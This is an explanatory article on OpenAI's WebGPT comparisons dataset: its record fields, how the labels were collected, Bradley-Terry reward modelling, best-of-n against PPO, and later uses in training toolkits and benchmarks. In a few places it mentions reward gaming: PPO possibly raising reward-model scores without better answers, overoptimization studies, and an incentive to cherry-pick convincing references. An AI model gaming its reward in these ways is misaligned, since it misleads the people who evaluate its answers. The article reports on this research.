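# The WebGPT comparisons dataset

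## What is in the dataset, and how does a model learn from it?

The WebGPT comparisons are a public dataset of 19,578 human judgements. Each comparison contains a question, two answers, and a person's judgement of which answer is better. OpenAI published the dataset with its paper on WebGPT, a question-answering system from December 2021 that searched the web and cited what it found. Researchers mostly use this kind of data to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, with higher scores for answers people are more likely to prefer. Developers can then train another model to produce high-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists WebGPT among the early applications of RLHF to language models, alongside summarization and instruction following.

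WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, which OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to operate a text-only web browser. According to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), the model received a written summary at each step, which included the question, part of the current page and the passages quoted so far. It responded with one command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The model had no memory of earlier steps beyond what the summary contained. In one example from the paper, the question is how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts, and the summary lists a search, a click on a page called "Gifts From Crows", and one sentence quoted from that page.

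The model browsed until it gave the command to stop or reached a limit on the number of actions or the total length of the extracts. If it had saved at least one extract, it then wrote an answer of about a paragraph, citing the extracts by number.

GPT-3 had not been trained to use the browser's commands, so OpenAI first recorded people using the browser to answer questions and trained the model to copy around 6,000 of these demonstrations. This taught the model the task, but copying optimizes for resemblance to the demonstrators, and Nakano and colleagues argued that it was unlikely to take a model far beyond human performance. They wanted to optimize the quality of the answers directly, so they needed people to judge them.

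Part of the reason for asking people which of two answers is better, rather than asking for a mark out of ten, comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In that paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots by having people choose between pairs of short video clips. In some domains, they found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores and just as useful for learning. Their approach also suits tasks where people can recognize a good result but can't produce one.

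A person judging a long answer may also have no idea whether a claim in it is true. The citations help because checking whether an extract supports a claim is much easier than checking the claim from scratch. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the system that this check is also less ambiguous, which reduces noise in the judgements.

### The fields of a record

Appendix K of the WebGPT paper describes the dataset. The dataset includes every comparison that OpenAI had marked as suitable for reward modeling by the end of the project, about nine-tenths of the 21,548 it had collected. Each comparison is a pair of records, one for each answer, and each record has five fields.

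The *question* field is the same in both records and contains the text of the question, the name of the dataset it came from and a unique ID. Nearly all the questions come from ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". OpenAI joined the title of each post to its body text and put "Explain:" in front of anything not phrased as a question, so a post titled "gravity" became "Explain: gravity". The dataset name is worth checking because some of the questions from other sources look quite different. They include school science questions with multiple-choice options attached, and requests to fact-check, claim by claim, an answer that another model had written.

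*Quotes* holds the extracts saved as references during browsing, each titled with the page's title and domain name. Each of the two answers has its own set. No reference should come from Reddit or Quora, because OpenAI removed links to both sites to keep the model from copying existing answers. *Answer* is the final text.

The *tokens* field repeats much of this material in the form a model takes as input. Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text that each have a number, and OpenAI used the tokenizer of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. The field is split into a prefix, which contains the question and the quotes with some truncation, and a completion, which is the answer. OpenAI's reward model took exactly these two parts, joined together, as its input, so it scored each answer without the rest of the pages the quotes came from. Anyone whose model uses a different tokenizer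 can rebuild the input from the text fields, but then has to decide what to cut.

Each answer also has a *score*, a number from -1 to 1 for how strongly the labeler (the paid contractor who judged the pair) preferred it. The two scores sum to zero, and the preferred answer has the positive one. In a tie, where the labeler rated the answers equally good, both scores are 0.

Here is a pair of records, invented for illustration and much shorter than a real one:

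| Field | Record for answer A | Record for answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why do onions make you cry? (source: ELI5, with an ID) | Same question, source and ID |
| Quotes | "Cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates the eyes." From "Onion chemistry", an invented science site | "Many cooks cry when they chop onions." From "Kitchen tips", an invented cookery site |
| Answer | Cutting an onion releases a gas, and the gas irritates your eyes. | Onions make you cry because they smell so strong. |
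| Tokens | The question and the extract, then the answer, as token numbers | The same layout, with B's extract and answer |
| Score | 0.5 | -0.5 |

Answer B gives a cause that its extract does not support, and OpenAI asked labelers to treat unsupported information as a serious fault. The invented answers leave out the bracketed numbers that real answers use to cite their extracts.

### From judgements to a reward model

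To build the reward model, OpenAI took the model it had trained on demonstrations and removed the final layer, the part that turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next token. It then trained what remained to output a single number. Call the numbers for the two answers r_A and r_B. The predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

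The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In Lambert's account, each item has a hidden positive strength p, and A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_A), we get the sigmoid. Chess ratings use a similar idea, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Nakano and colleagues call their reward an Elo score, and a one-point difference on their scale corresponds to about a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred.

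Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), whose method WebGPT follows, set a zero point after training by shifting the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Both answers in a comparison address the same question, so adding 5 to the score of every answer about onions would not change any prediction on the training data. A higher score for an onion answer than for a gravity answer therefore need not mean that people would like the onion answer better.

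Training adjusts the model to lower a cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the verdict the labeler actually reached. For one comparison, with P short for the predicted chance that A wins, the loss is

−y ln(P) − (1 − y) ln(1 − P),

where y is 1 if the labeler preferred A, 0 if the labeler preferred B, and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the model gives the answers r_A = 1.2 and r_B = 0.2. The gap is 1, and P is sigmoid(1), or 73%. The loss then depends on the verdict:

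| Labeler's verdict | y | Loss | Slope of the loss as the gap grows (P − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| B is better | 0 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

The slope of the loss shows how the model learns from the comparison. If the labeler preferred A, the loss falls as the gap widens, so training moves the two scores a little further apart. If the labeler preferred B, training pushes the scores together nearly three times as hard, because the model's prediction was wrong. A tie also pulls the scores together, but gently. The loss on a tie is lowest when the scores are equal, at 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), whereas the loss on a clear verdict can get arbitrarily close to zero. A dataset with many ties therefore has a minimum average loss that no reward model can get below, and this minimum is not a sign of bad training. Christiano and colleagues,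 who also gave ties a 50/50 label, remarked that ties are still quite informative as long as they are not too common.

OpenAI used only the sign of the stored score in training, so the invented pair above, with 0.5 and -0.5, would have had the same effect as a pair with 1 and -1. This discards the strength of the preference, which later researchers have tried to use. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares the standard loss with a version that multiplies it by that strength. When the model scores the rejected answer 1 point above the preferred one, the standard loss is 1.31 whatever the strength, while the scaled loss is 1.31 for a slight preference and 3.94 for one marked three times as strong. The argument for scaling is that people make more mistakes when they prefer one answer only slightly, so those judgments should count for less. The WebGPT release includes the strengths, so anyone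 can try the scaled loss on it.

A tired or careless person can pick the worse answer however obvious the choice. The formula doesn't seem to allow for this enough, because its predicted chance of such a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two scores grows. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time, which would lower the prediction in the worked example from 73% to about 71%. The correction matters more when the scores are far apart, because the plain formula would then treat an accidental click as strong evidence. According to Lambert, most preference tuning is still based on the plain Bradley–Terry model.

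There are two common ways to use a reward model to get better answers. The simpler is best-of-n, also called rejection sampling, which samples n answers to a question and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. OpenAI used 4, 16 or 64 answers. Best-of-n needs no further training, but it takes more computation every time someone asks a question. It also avoids the problem of comparing scores across questions, because all the candidates answer the same one.

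The alternative is to change the model itself with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model browses and writes an answer, the reward model scores the result, and PPO adjusts the model in small steps so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model it had started with. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues give, the full reward for an output is

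r − β log(p_new / p_start),

where r is the reward model's score, p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model assign to that output, and β sets how heavily drift counts. The penalty keeps the model from wandering off into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores may be worthless.

### What the fields leave out

None of the fields listed in Appendix K identifies the labeler, so a researcher who finds two conflicting judgements cannot tell whether two people disagreed or one person was inconsistent.

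The dataset also has no field for the model that wrote an answer, or for its training method and settings. Nakano and colleagues sampled answers in what they call an ad hoc manner, from models of several sizes (mainly the largest, with 175 billion parameters) and with various combinations of training methods and settings. They had collected many of the comparisons to evaluate those models and included them so they would not go to waste.

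Humans wrote some of the answers in the dataset. The paper's main text defines comparisons as pairs of model-generated answers, but Appendix K describes the completion in the *tokens* field as "given by the model or human". This is consistent with OpenAI's evaluations, in which labelers compared WebGPT's answers with the demonstrators' answers using the same procedure that produced the training comparisons. No listed field marks the human answers, so users cannot simply filter them out.

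The dataset also lacks the labelers' detailed annotations. The labeling interface let them rate how trustworthy the references were, mark how well each claim was supported, and compare the answers on points such as coherence, but the *score* field has only their overall verdict. For the onion pair, it would show that A won, but not whether B lost because of its unsupported claim or for some other reason. The search queries and the pages that the model opened but did not quote are missing too.

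Appendix K doesn't describe a split into training and test data. OpenAI trained its final reward models on around 16,000 comparisons and kept about 5,500 for evaluation, but none of the five fields shows which comparisons were in each group. Researchers have to make their own split, so accuracy figures from different groups may be based on different test comparisons. They can use the question IDs to keep comparisons that share a question on the same side of the split.

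## How were the comparisons collected, and what did OpenAI do with them?

OpenAI collected 21,548 comparisons, 98% of them on ELI5 questions. Nakano and colleagues mixed in a few hundred from other sources for variety:

| Source of the questions | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| ELI5 | 21,068 |
| Fact-checks of a model's answers to ELI5 questions | 185 |
| TriviaQA (short questions from trivia websites) | 134 |
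| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science), harder set | 84 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge, easier set | 77 |

OpenAI left 1,970 comparisons out of the release as unsuitable for reward modeling, but Appendix K doesn't explain what made a comparison unsuitable. Labelers could flag a question that made no sense and skip the rest of the task, so flagged questions may account for some of the omitted comparisons.

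OpenAI pooled answers from different models in an ad hoc way, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done for their summarization dataset. Stiennon and colleagues thought that a simpler, more systematic approach would probably have given similar results. Most of the WebGPT answers came from models trained only to imitate demonstrations, with or without best-of-n selection. Few came from models trained with PPO, which may have affected the results described below.

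### The labelers

OpenAI first hired freelancers through Upwork, then collected more data through the data-labeling company Surge AI. Ten Upwork contractors provided about a quarter of the data, and 46 from Surge AI provided the rest. The five most productive people provided about half. These figures include demonstrations as well as comparisons, so those five people's exact share of the comparisons is unknown. If they also made half of the comparisons, they averaged more than 2,000 each, or about nine weeks of full-time work. Their preferences would then strongly influence a reward model trained on the data.

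Most of the contractors had an undergraduate degree or higher. OpenAI gave them a video and a detailed instruction document, put them through a paid trial of a few hours, and checked their trial work by hand. It paid by the hour, so labelers had no financial reason to rush. A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so the whole collection took roughly 3,600 hours.

Nakano and colleagues saw no straightforward way to break their labeling task into much simpler pieces, though they knew the conventional wisdom that such tasks should be quick and repeatable. They surveyed the contractors three times, leaving out anyone who had completed fewer than 32 tasks. The vast majority of respondents enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, while a significant minority found the work repetitive.

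### How a labeler judged a pair

The full procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or if the system should not answer it.
2. Go through the first answer, along with the references it cites.
3. Judge how far those references can be trusted.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well the references support it and how relevant it is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
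6. Compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, coherence, and the usefulness of what they say at different levels of support.
7. Weigh everything up and give a final verdict on overall usefulness.

Each rating in the last two steps had five options, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". For the final verdict, OpenAI told labelers to use their best judgment but to consider these criteria, roughly in descending order of priority:

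- whether the answer contains unsupported information
- whether it answers the core question
- whether it gives additional helpful information
- how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
- how much irrelevant information it contains, which could count for more in extreme cases.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Labelers did not have to judge whether claims were true. Nakano and colleagues thought that would be difficult and subjective, since claims can be technical or vague. They argued that labelers agree more often when they only check support, which makes each comparison more useful for training.

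The drawback of judging claims by their support is that a true but obscure claim with no reference counts against an answer, while a false claim passes if the labeler trusts the page it came from. In one example from the paper, WebGPT relied on a bad page when asked whether making a wish leads to success, and replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that it had made difficult judgment calls about which sources are reliable and which claims are too obvious to need a reference. It did not think the model had picked up on much of this nuance. Training on such judgments also gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that labelers will find convincing.

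For most of the project, OpenAI required labelers to complete all seven steps only 10% of the time. In the other 90%, everything except the final verdict was optional. Towards the end, OpenAI removed the question flags, which it thought labelers were overusing, and required ratings for unsupported information and coherence. A score in the dataset may therefore be based on a claim-by-claim check or on a careful read and an overall impression.

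OpenAI used only the final verdict for training. Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other annotations, hoping this would help it learn which features were relevant, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. They still considered the idea promising.

### How often people agreed

To check quality, the researchers judged about 100 comparisons themselves and had every labeler judge the same ones. Researchers and labelers agreed 74% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so both rates are a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

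The rates also depend on how one counts ties. OpenAI counted a tie against a clear verdict as half an agreement. Suppose two labelers judge the same 100 pairs. They pick the same winner in 58 and opposite winners in 17. In 20 pairs only one of them calls a tie, and in 5 both do. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce OpenAI's 73%:

| How to count ties | Calculation | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
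| A tie against a clear verdict is half an agreement | (58 + 5 + 10) / 100 | 73% |
| A tie against a clear verdict is a disagreement | (58 + 5) / 100 | 63% |
| Leave out every pair that either person called a tie | 58 / 75 | 77% |

Stiennon and colleagues used the last of these rules and found that their labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. WebGPT's reported rate is almost identical, and it would probably have been somewhat higher under the same rule. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time and a separate group agreed 77.3%. WebGPT's labelers were about as consistent as others doing this kind of work, even though they had long answers and references to read.

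People disagree partly because their tastes differ and partly because one of them misses something. In the summarization project, researchers usually agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the pair, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparison. This suggests that oversights cause much of the disagreement, although discussion can also just lead people to adopt a colleague's view. Taking the majority verdict of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one judgment per pair, to cover as many pairs as possible.

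### How the reward model improved with more data

OpenAI trained reward models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters on its roughly 16,000 training comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by only about 0.4 points, and the trend for parameters was noisier. The largest model is 230 times the size of the smallest, or nearly eight doublings. At these rates, that increase in size would raise accuracy by about 3 points, and quadrupling the number of comparisons would raise it by about 3.6. But at 10 minutes per comparison, even doubling the training set would take labelers almost 2,700 hours.

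Stiennon and colleagues had found the opposite pattern: doubling the data added about 1.1 points, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. They used between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and models of up to 13 billion parameters. WebGPT's dataset was near the bottom of that range and its model was far larger than any of theirs, so it may have been limited more by data than by model size. But the tasks also differ, and two projects are not enough to separate these explanations.

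A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to better answers, and there the returns to data seem to diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. They trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its judgments, optimized answers against the small models, and measured how much the large model's score rose. The gain was roughly proportional to

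√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far optimization has moved the model from its starting point. It is the average of log(p_new / p_start), the drift term in the PPO penalty, over the new model's outputs. If K is small, extra comparisons hardly help because the optimization is too weak to exploit them. If K is large, the comparisons are the limit.

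The square root of a logarithm comes from a simple selection problem. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of m random answers beats the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations. More comparisons make it possible to pick the best from a larger set, but this margin grows very slowly as the set gets larger. Going from 16,000 to 32,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 3.5%. Aouad and colleagues found that the law fitted both best-of-n and another way of optimizing, and that it held when they added noise to the judgments. They did not test it on human judgments of cited answers, so the 3.5% is only a rough guide for WebGPT.

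### Best-of-n against PPO

OpenAI used the reward model for both best-of-n selection and PPO, and best-of-n did better. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time. The PPO version won 58% of the time against the same baseline. On the reward model's scale, these rates correspond to gains of 0.75 and 0.32 points, so selection helped more than twice as much as PPO. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, best-of-64 would beat PPO about 61% of the time.

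Labelers preferred the best-of-64 system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues took this as evidence that human feedback was essential, since they wouldn't expect a model that only imitates the demonstrators to win more than half the time. They admitted that such a model still could if it made fewer careless errors than the people it copied.

Contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For that test OpenAI removed WebGPT's citations, hired new contractors and gave them much shorter instructions, which told them to check facts with a search engine. The researchers put more weight on the 56% result against human demonstrators, partly because checking answers without references is hard and partly because contractors could still recognize WebGPT's answers by their style.

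Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons why PPO did worse than best-of-64 when optimizing against the same reward model. Best-of-64 uses far more computation per question, and having many attempts may itself help. It also suits browsing, because a model can't know in advance which pages will be useful. With 64 attempts, it can visit many more sites, and the reward model can then evaluate what it found with hindsight. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, also mentions this explanation and adds that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost.

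Another possible reason is that few of the comparisons involved PPO models. The reward model therefore had little training in judging the kinds of answers that PPO produces, which may have made it easier for PPO to raise the score without improving the answer. PPO also has many more settings to tune than best-of-n, which has almost none. Finally, careful tuning of the baseline, the model trained on demonstrations, closed much of the gap that OpenAI had originally seen between it and the PPO model.

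PPO also moved the model much further from where it started. OpenAI stopped training the largest model at a KL divergence of about 12 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 nats for n = 64. PPO went nearly four times as far for less than half the gain. This doesn't prove that PPO went too far, because a model can change in many ways that don't affect quality.

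*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared the methods in a more controlled setting. Schulman and Hilton had both worked on WebGPT. As in the 2026 experiments, a large reward model stood in for the labelers, so the researchers could easily measure the "true" score of any answer. PPO again used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, but its true score eventually peaked higher. The main experiments used ordinary written instructions with no web browsing, so this result fits the idea that browsing gave best-of-n a special advantage in WebGPT. However, Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that they saw visually similar results with WebGPT, without giving figures. The browsing explanation is plausible, but nobody has isolated the effect of browsing.

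Combining the two methods didn't help much either. Selecting among the PPO model's answers was hardly better than selecting among the original model's, so OpenAI left PPO out of its main evaluations. One likely reason is that PPO makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from. Nakano and colleagues suggested changing the reinforcement learning objective to optimize the result after selection. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) applies this approach to models whose best-of-n results at large n had worsened after reinforcement learning. It trains them to raise the highest reward among k samples, so a model can be rewarded for unusual attempts as long as one of the samples turns out well.

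Best-of-64 requires the model to browse and write an answer 64 times for every question, so OpenAI estimated how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more samples. It found that choosing among several answers was usually worthwhile, but that generating too many wasted computation. The efficient combinations were 4 samples for the 760-million-parameter model, 16 for the 13-billion model and 64 for the 175-billion model. For these estimates, OpenAI scored the answers with a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, because the one used to choose them would tend to score them too highly. The second model's scores predicted human preferences well for up to 64 samples, though Nakano and colleagues expected the scores to be too high for much larger numbers.

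## How have researchers and training toolkits used it?

Researchers and developers have trained reward models on the WebGPT comparisons alone, combined the comparisons with other preference data, and used them to test models. Some of these uses appear only in bug reports or in model cards (short descriptions of models shared on the site Hugging Face), so details are often sparse.

### Training on the comparisons alone

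OpenAI's own reward models are the largest example. At the other end of the scale, the developer theblackcat102 describes four small ones in *Reward Model pretrained on openai/webgpt_comparison*. They started from RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two families of language models that people use mainly to classify text, and trained on 80% of the data. These are the results on the other 20%:

| Starting model | Accuracy | Loss |
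|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) | 56.2% | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa-large | 57.9% | 0.67 |
| ELECTRA-base | 57.0% | 0.70 |
| ELECTRA-large | 58.8% | 0.69 |

A model that gave each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred would have a loss of 0.69, and only RoBERTa-large clearly beat that. The two base models had slightly higher losses than 0.69, even though they picked the preferred answer more than half the time. They were probably too confident when they were wrong, which fits with theblackcat102's remark that the models overfitted easily.

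theblackcat102 blamed the low accuracy on small models' lack of world knowledge. In both families the large version did about 1.7 points better than the base version, which points the same way. But 20% of the dataset is only about 3,900 comparisons, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the gaps could partly be luck. The model card also contrasts these models with a 6-billion-parameter OpenAI reward model, which isn't one of the three sizes in the WebGPT paper.

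Other starting models worked less well. Training was unstable with two sizes of GPT-2. theblackcat102 also gave up on BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, because much of its size is taken up by vocabulary that never appears in an English-only dataset.

### Mixing it with other data in DeepSpeed-Chat

DeepSpeed-Chat is a Microsoft toolkit for training chatbots with the procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. According to *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023), a single script takes a pretrained model through three stages:

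1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate selected answers.
2. **Reward model training.** A separate model, usually a smaller one, learns from people's rankings of answers to the same question.
3. **PPO.** The model from stage 1 trains against the reward model on a set of questions.

In stage 3, the toolkit can optionally keep a running average of the model's weights, which often gives better answers than the final weights do. It can also mix ordinary next-word prediction into the PPO training so that the model doesn't get worse at standard benchmarks.

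In their main example, Yao and colleagues trained a chatbot with 13 billion parameters against a reward model with only 350 million. On eight GPUs, stage 1 took 2.5 hours, stage 2 took 15 minutes and stage 3 took 10.8 hours. With a reward model that small, adding a dataset of 20,000 comparisons to its training takes very little extra compute. The reward model is less than half the size of the smallest one OpenAI trained for WebGPT.

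The toolkit accepts several datasets at once. It converts them to a common format, blends them, and divides the result among the three stages. In *OPT-350m reward model by DeepSpeed-Chat*, a model card by the user zen-E, the split is 2, 4, 4: a fifth of the data for supervised fine-tuning and two-fifths for each of the other stages. If the WebGPT comparisons divide in the same proportions, the stages use them as follows:

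| Stage | Comparisons | What the stage needs from each one |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 3,900 | The question and the preferred answer |
| Reward model training | about 7,800 | The question and both answers |
| PPO | about 7,800 | The question |

The reward model would then train on about half as many WebGPT comparisons as OpenAI's did. At the rate OpenAI measured, halving the data lowers accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, though the other datasets in a mixture may make up for some of that. Stage 3 uses none of the human judgments, because the model writes new answers. In stage 1, the chatbot mostly imitates WebGPT, which wrote most of the answers.

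zen-E's script lists the WebGPT comparisons with five other datasets: three published by the user Dahoas, one by the user yitingxie, and Stanford's SHP. The same six appear in the same order in *Step2 training get a negative score and accuray is below 60%*, which is issue 322 in DeepSpeedExamples, Microsoft's collection of example code for the toolkit. Both users may have copied the list from one of Microsoft's own scripts, since zen-E's version still carries the company's copyright notice.

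The user who opened the issue, dlnlpchenliyu, had trained a 350-million-parameter reward model for one pass through the data on a single GPU. The model picked the preferred answer 59.9% of the time, and the preferred answers had an average score of −9.39. The user asked what was wrong with the script.

Only the differences between scores matter, so the negative average isn't a fault in itself. theblackcat102 tells users to shift the scores so that they average zero.

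The 59.9% accuracy is harder to explain. The script names no separate test data, so the figure presumably covers all six datasets and doesn't show how well the model did on the WebGPT pairs alone. One possible cause is the batch size, the number of comparisons the model processes before each update to its weights. The settings dlnlpchenliyu used give batches of 16, while zen-E, who found this kind of reward model very sensitive to batch size, used settings that give 256 on two GPUs. But zen-E gives no accuracy figure, so comparing the two runs can't show whether batch size was the cause.

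It isn't clear whether zen-E's model was trained on the WebGPT data, because the script lists six datasets but, according to the description above it, the model was fine-tuned on four. Counting the model cards that mention the dataset would therefore overstate how many people have trained on it.

### What a common format loses

The usual format for preference data, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *RewardBench 2*, is a prompt with one "chosen" answer and one "rejected" answer. Here is what happens to the invented onion pair from earlier when someone converts it to that format:

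| WebGPT records | Chosen/rejected format |
|---|---|
| Question, with its source and ID | Prompt: the question |
| Answer A: a gas irritates your eyes | Chosen answer |
| Answer B: onions smell so strong | Rejected answer |
| Separate quotes for A and B | No place for them |
| Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 | Only the fact that A won |

The quotes are the biggest loss. They can't go in the prompt because the two answers share one prompt but have separate quotes. A developer could paste them into the answers, but then the chatbot would learn in stage 1 to write quotations it had never looked up. Length is also a problem, because zen-E's script allows 512 tokens in total, which is fewer than 400 words of ordinary English.

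To see why the quotes matter, suppose that both answers consist of the same sentence, "Cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates your eyes." Answer A cites a chemistry site that explains this, while Answer B cites a page of kitchen tips that doesn't mention gas. A labeler following OpenAI's instructions might well prefer A because its reference supports the claim. Without the quotes, the reward model receives two identical texts and must score them the same, so it learns nothing from the pair. Real answers are never quite this alike, but whenever the labeler's preference was based on the references, the model can only fit that preference to some other difference between the texts.

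The bracketed citation numbers cause a smaller problem. If the developer removes the quotes but keeps the numbers, the chatbot may learn to cite sources that don't exist. Deleting the numbers as well leaves the reward model unable to distinguish a well-cited answer from one with no citations.

Ties don't fit the format either, since neither answer won. A developer can leave them out or name a winner arbitrarily. OpenAI's loss pulls the scores of tied answers together, whereas naming a winner trains the model to push them apart and learn a preference the labeler didn't have. If the choice of winner is unrelated to the content, these errors should mostly cancel out over many ties. They still add noise, and a small reward model that overfits easily may memorize some of it.

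### Using it as a test set

The comparisons can also serve as test questions for a chatbot. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Qiu and Fu (June 2026) used them to test a model with 7 billion parameters before and after training it further on 11,000 comparisons from another dataset, UltraFeedback.

Their training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each answer's score r with

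β log(p_new / p_start),

the same expression that serves as the drift penalty in PPO. Training on a comparison therefore makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Yu and colleagues tested both versions of the model on the first 100 prompts in the WebGPT dataset. They treated the higher-scored WebGPT answer to each prompt as the reference and measured how closely each new answer resembled it. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases that two texts share, and cosine similarity, which compares lists of numbers that represent the texts.

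The results were mixed. On average, the original model's answers contained 45% of the words in the reference, compared with 31% after DPO. Cosine similarity was 0.960 for both versions. BLEU was slightly higher after DPO, but both scores were effectively zero (below 10⁻⁵⁹). Yu and colleagues concluded that the dataset was not a valid way to tell the two versions apart, and suggested that factual questions with a single right answer leave little room for improvement.

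A more likely problem is the choice of metrics, which measure word overlap with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Cutting an onion releases a gas, and the gas irritates your eyes." The sentence "Cutting an onion releases a smell, and the smell irritates your eyes" gives the wrong cause but contains 10 of the reference's 12 words. "A chemical escapes when you chop it, which stings" is right but shares only the word "a". Overlap measures how much a model writes like WebGPT, and a model can get better or worse at answering questions without writing any more like WebGPT. The reference also may not be a good answer, because its higher score only means that a labeler preferred it to one other answer.

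One of the paper's examples shows what the metrics can miss. The question asks which government department the Met Office, Britain's weather service, joined in July 2011. Before DPO, the model said when the Met Office was founded and what it does, but didn't name a department. After DPO, it named the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills. Yu and colleagues described both answers as detailed and accurate, but only the second answers the question. OpenAI's labelers were told to give high priority to the core question, so they would probably have clearly preferred the second answer.

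The first 100 prompts also seem unrepresentative of the dataset. Yu and colleagues describe most of them as factual questions with one correct answer, which sounds much more like TriviaQA than ELI5. TriviaQA supplied only 134 of the 21,548 comparisons that OpenAI collected, so a random sample of 100 would probably contain at most one TriviaQA question. A random sample would have been a fairer test of the long explanations that make up most of the dataset.

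Yu and colleagues did not use the rejected answers. DPO gives every answer an implicit score, so they could have checked how often their trained model scored the preferred WebGPT answer above the rejected one. That would have tested whether the model shared the labelers' preferences, without requiring its wording to match a reference.

Newer test sets for reward models differ considerably from the WebGPT comparisons. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four. Guessing gets 25%, compared with 50% on pairs like those in the WebGPT comparisons, which leaves a wider range of scores for separating weak models from strong ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula extended to four answers, a reward model that is right on 60% of pairs would find the best of four about 33% of the time.

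Malik and colleagues also chose to test correctness, partly because preferences are subjective. Programs check whether an answer follows a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u. For factual questions, two language models judge each answer separately, and the benchmark uses the answer only if they agree. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. This lowers the risk that a reward model has already trained on them, a concern with a dataset that has been public for years.

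One part of RewardBench 2 tests reward models on questions that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Scores of 2.0 for red, 1.8 for green and 0.5 for brown would pass. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 would put the answers in the right order but fail, because red and green would be 3 points apart and green and brown only 1.

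An 8-billion-parameter reward model had the highest average score in Malik and colleagues' results, at 84.1%. They warn against choosing a reward model for PPO by score alone, because results could be much worse when the reward model and the chatbot came from different model families.

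## How much can a reward model learn from it?

Published reward models trained on the comparisons match the labeler's choice only about 60% of the time on pairs they haven't seen. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, compared trained models with much simpler rules. They dropped the ties, trained on 70% of the data and tested on 1,923 pairs of model-written answers:

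| Method of picking the better answer | Matches the labeler |
|---|---|
| Choose at random | 49% |
| ROUGE (word overlap with Reddit answers) | 53% |
| QAFactEval (checks the answer against its references) | 54% |
| Length heuristic (pick the longer answer) | 57% |
| Longformer | 59% |
| GPT-3 Curie, fine-tuned | 59% |
| Longformer, with the references | 61% |

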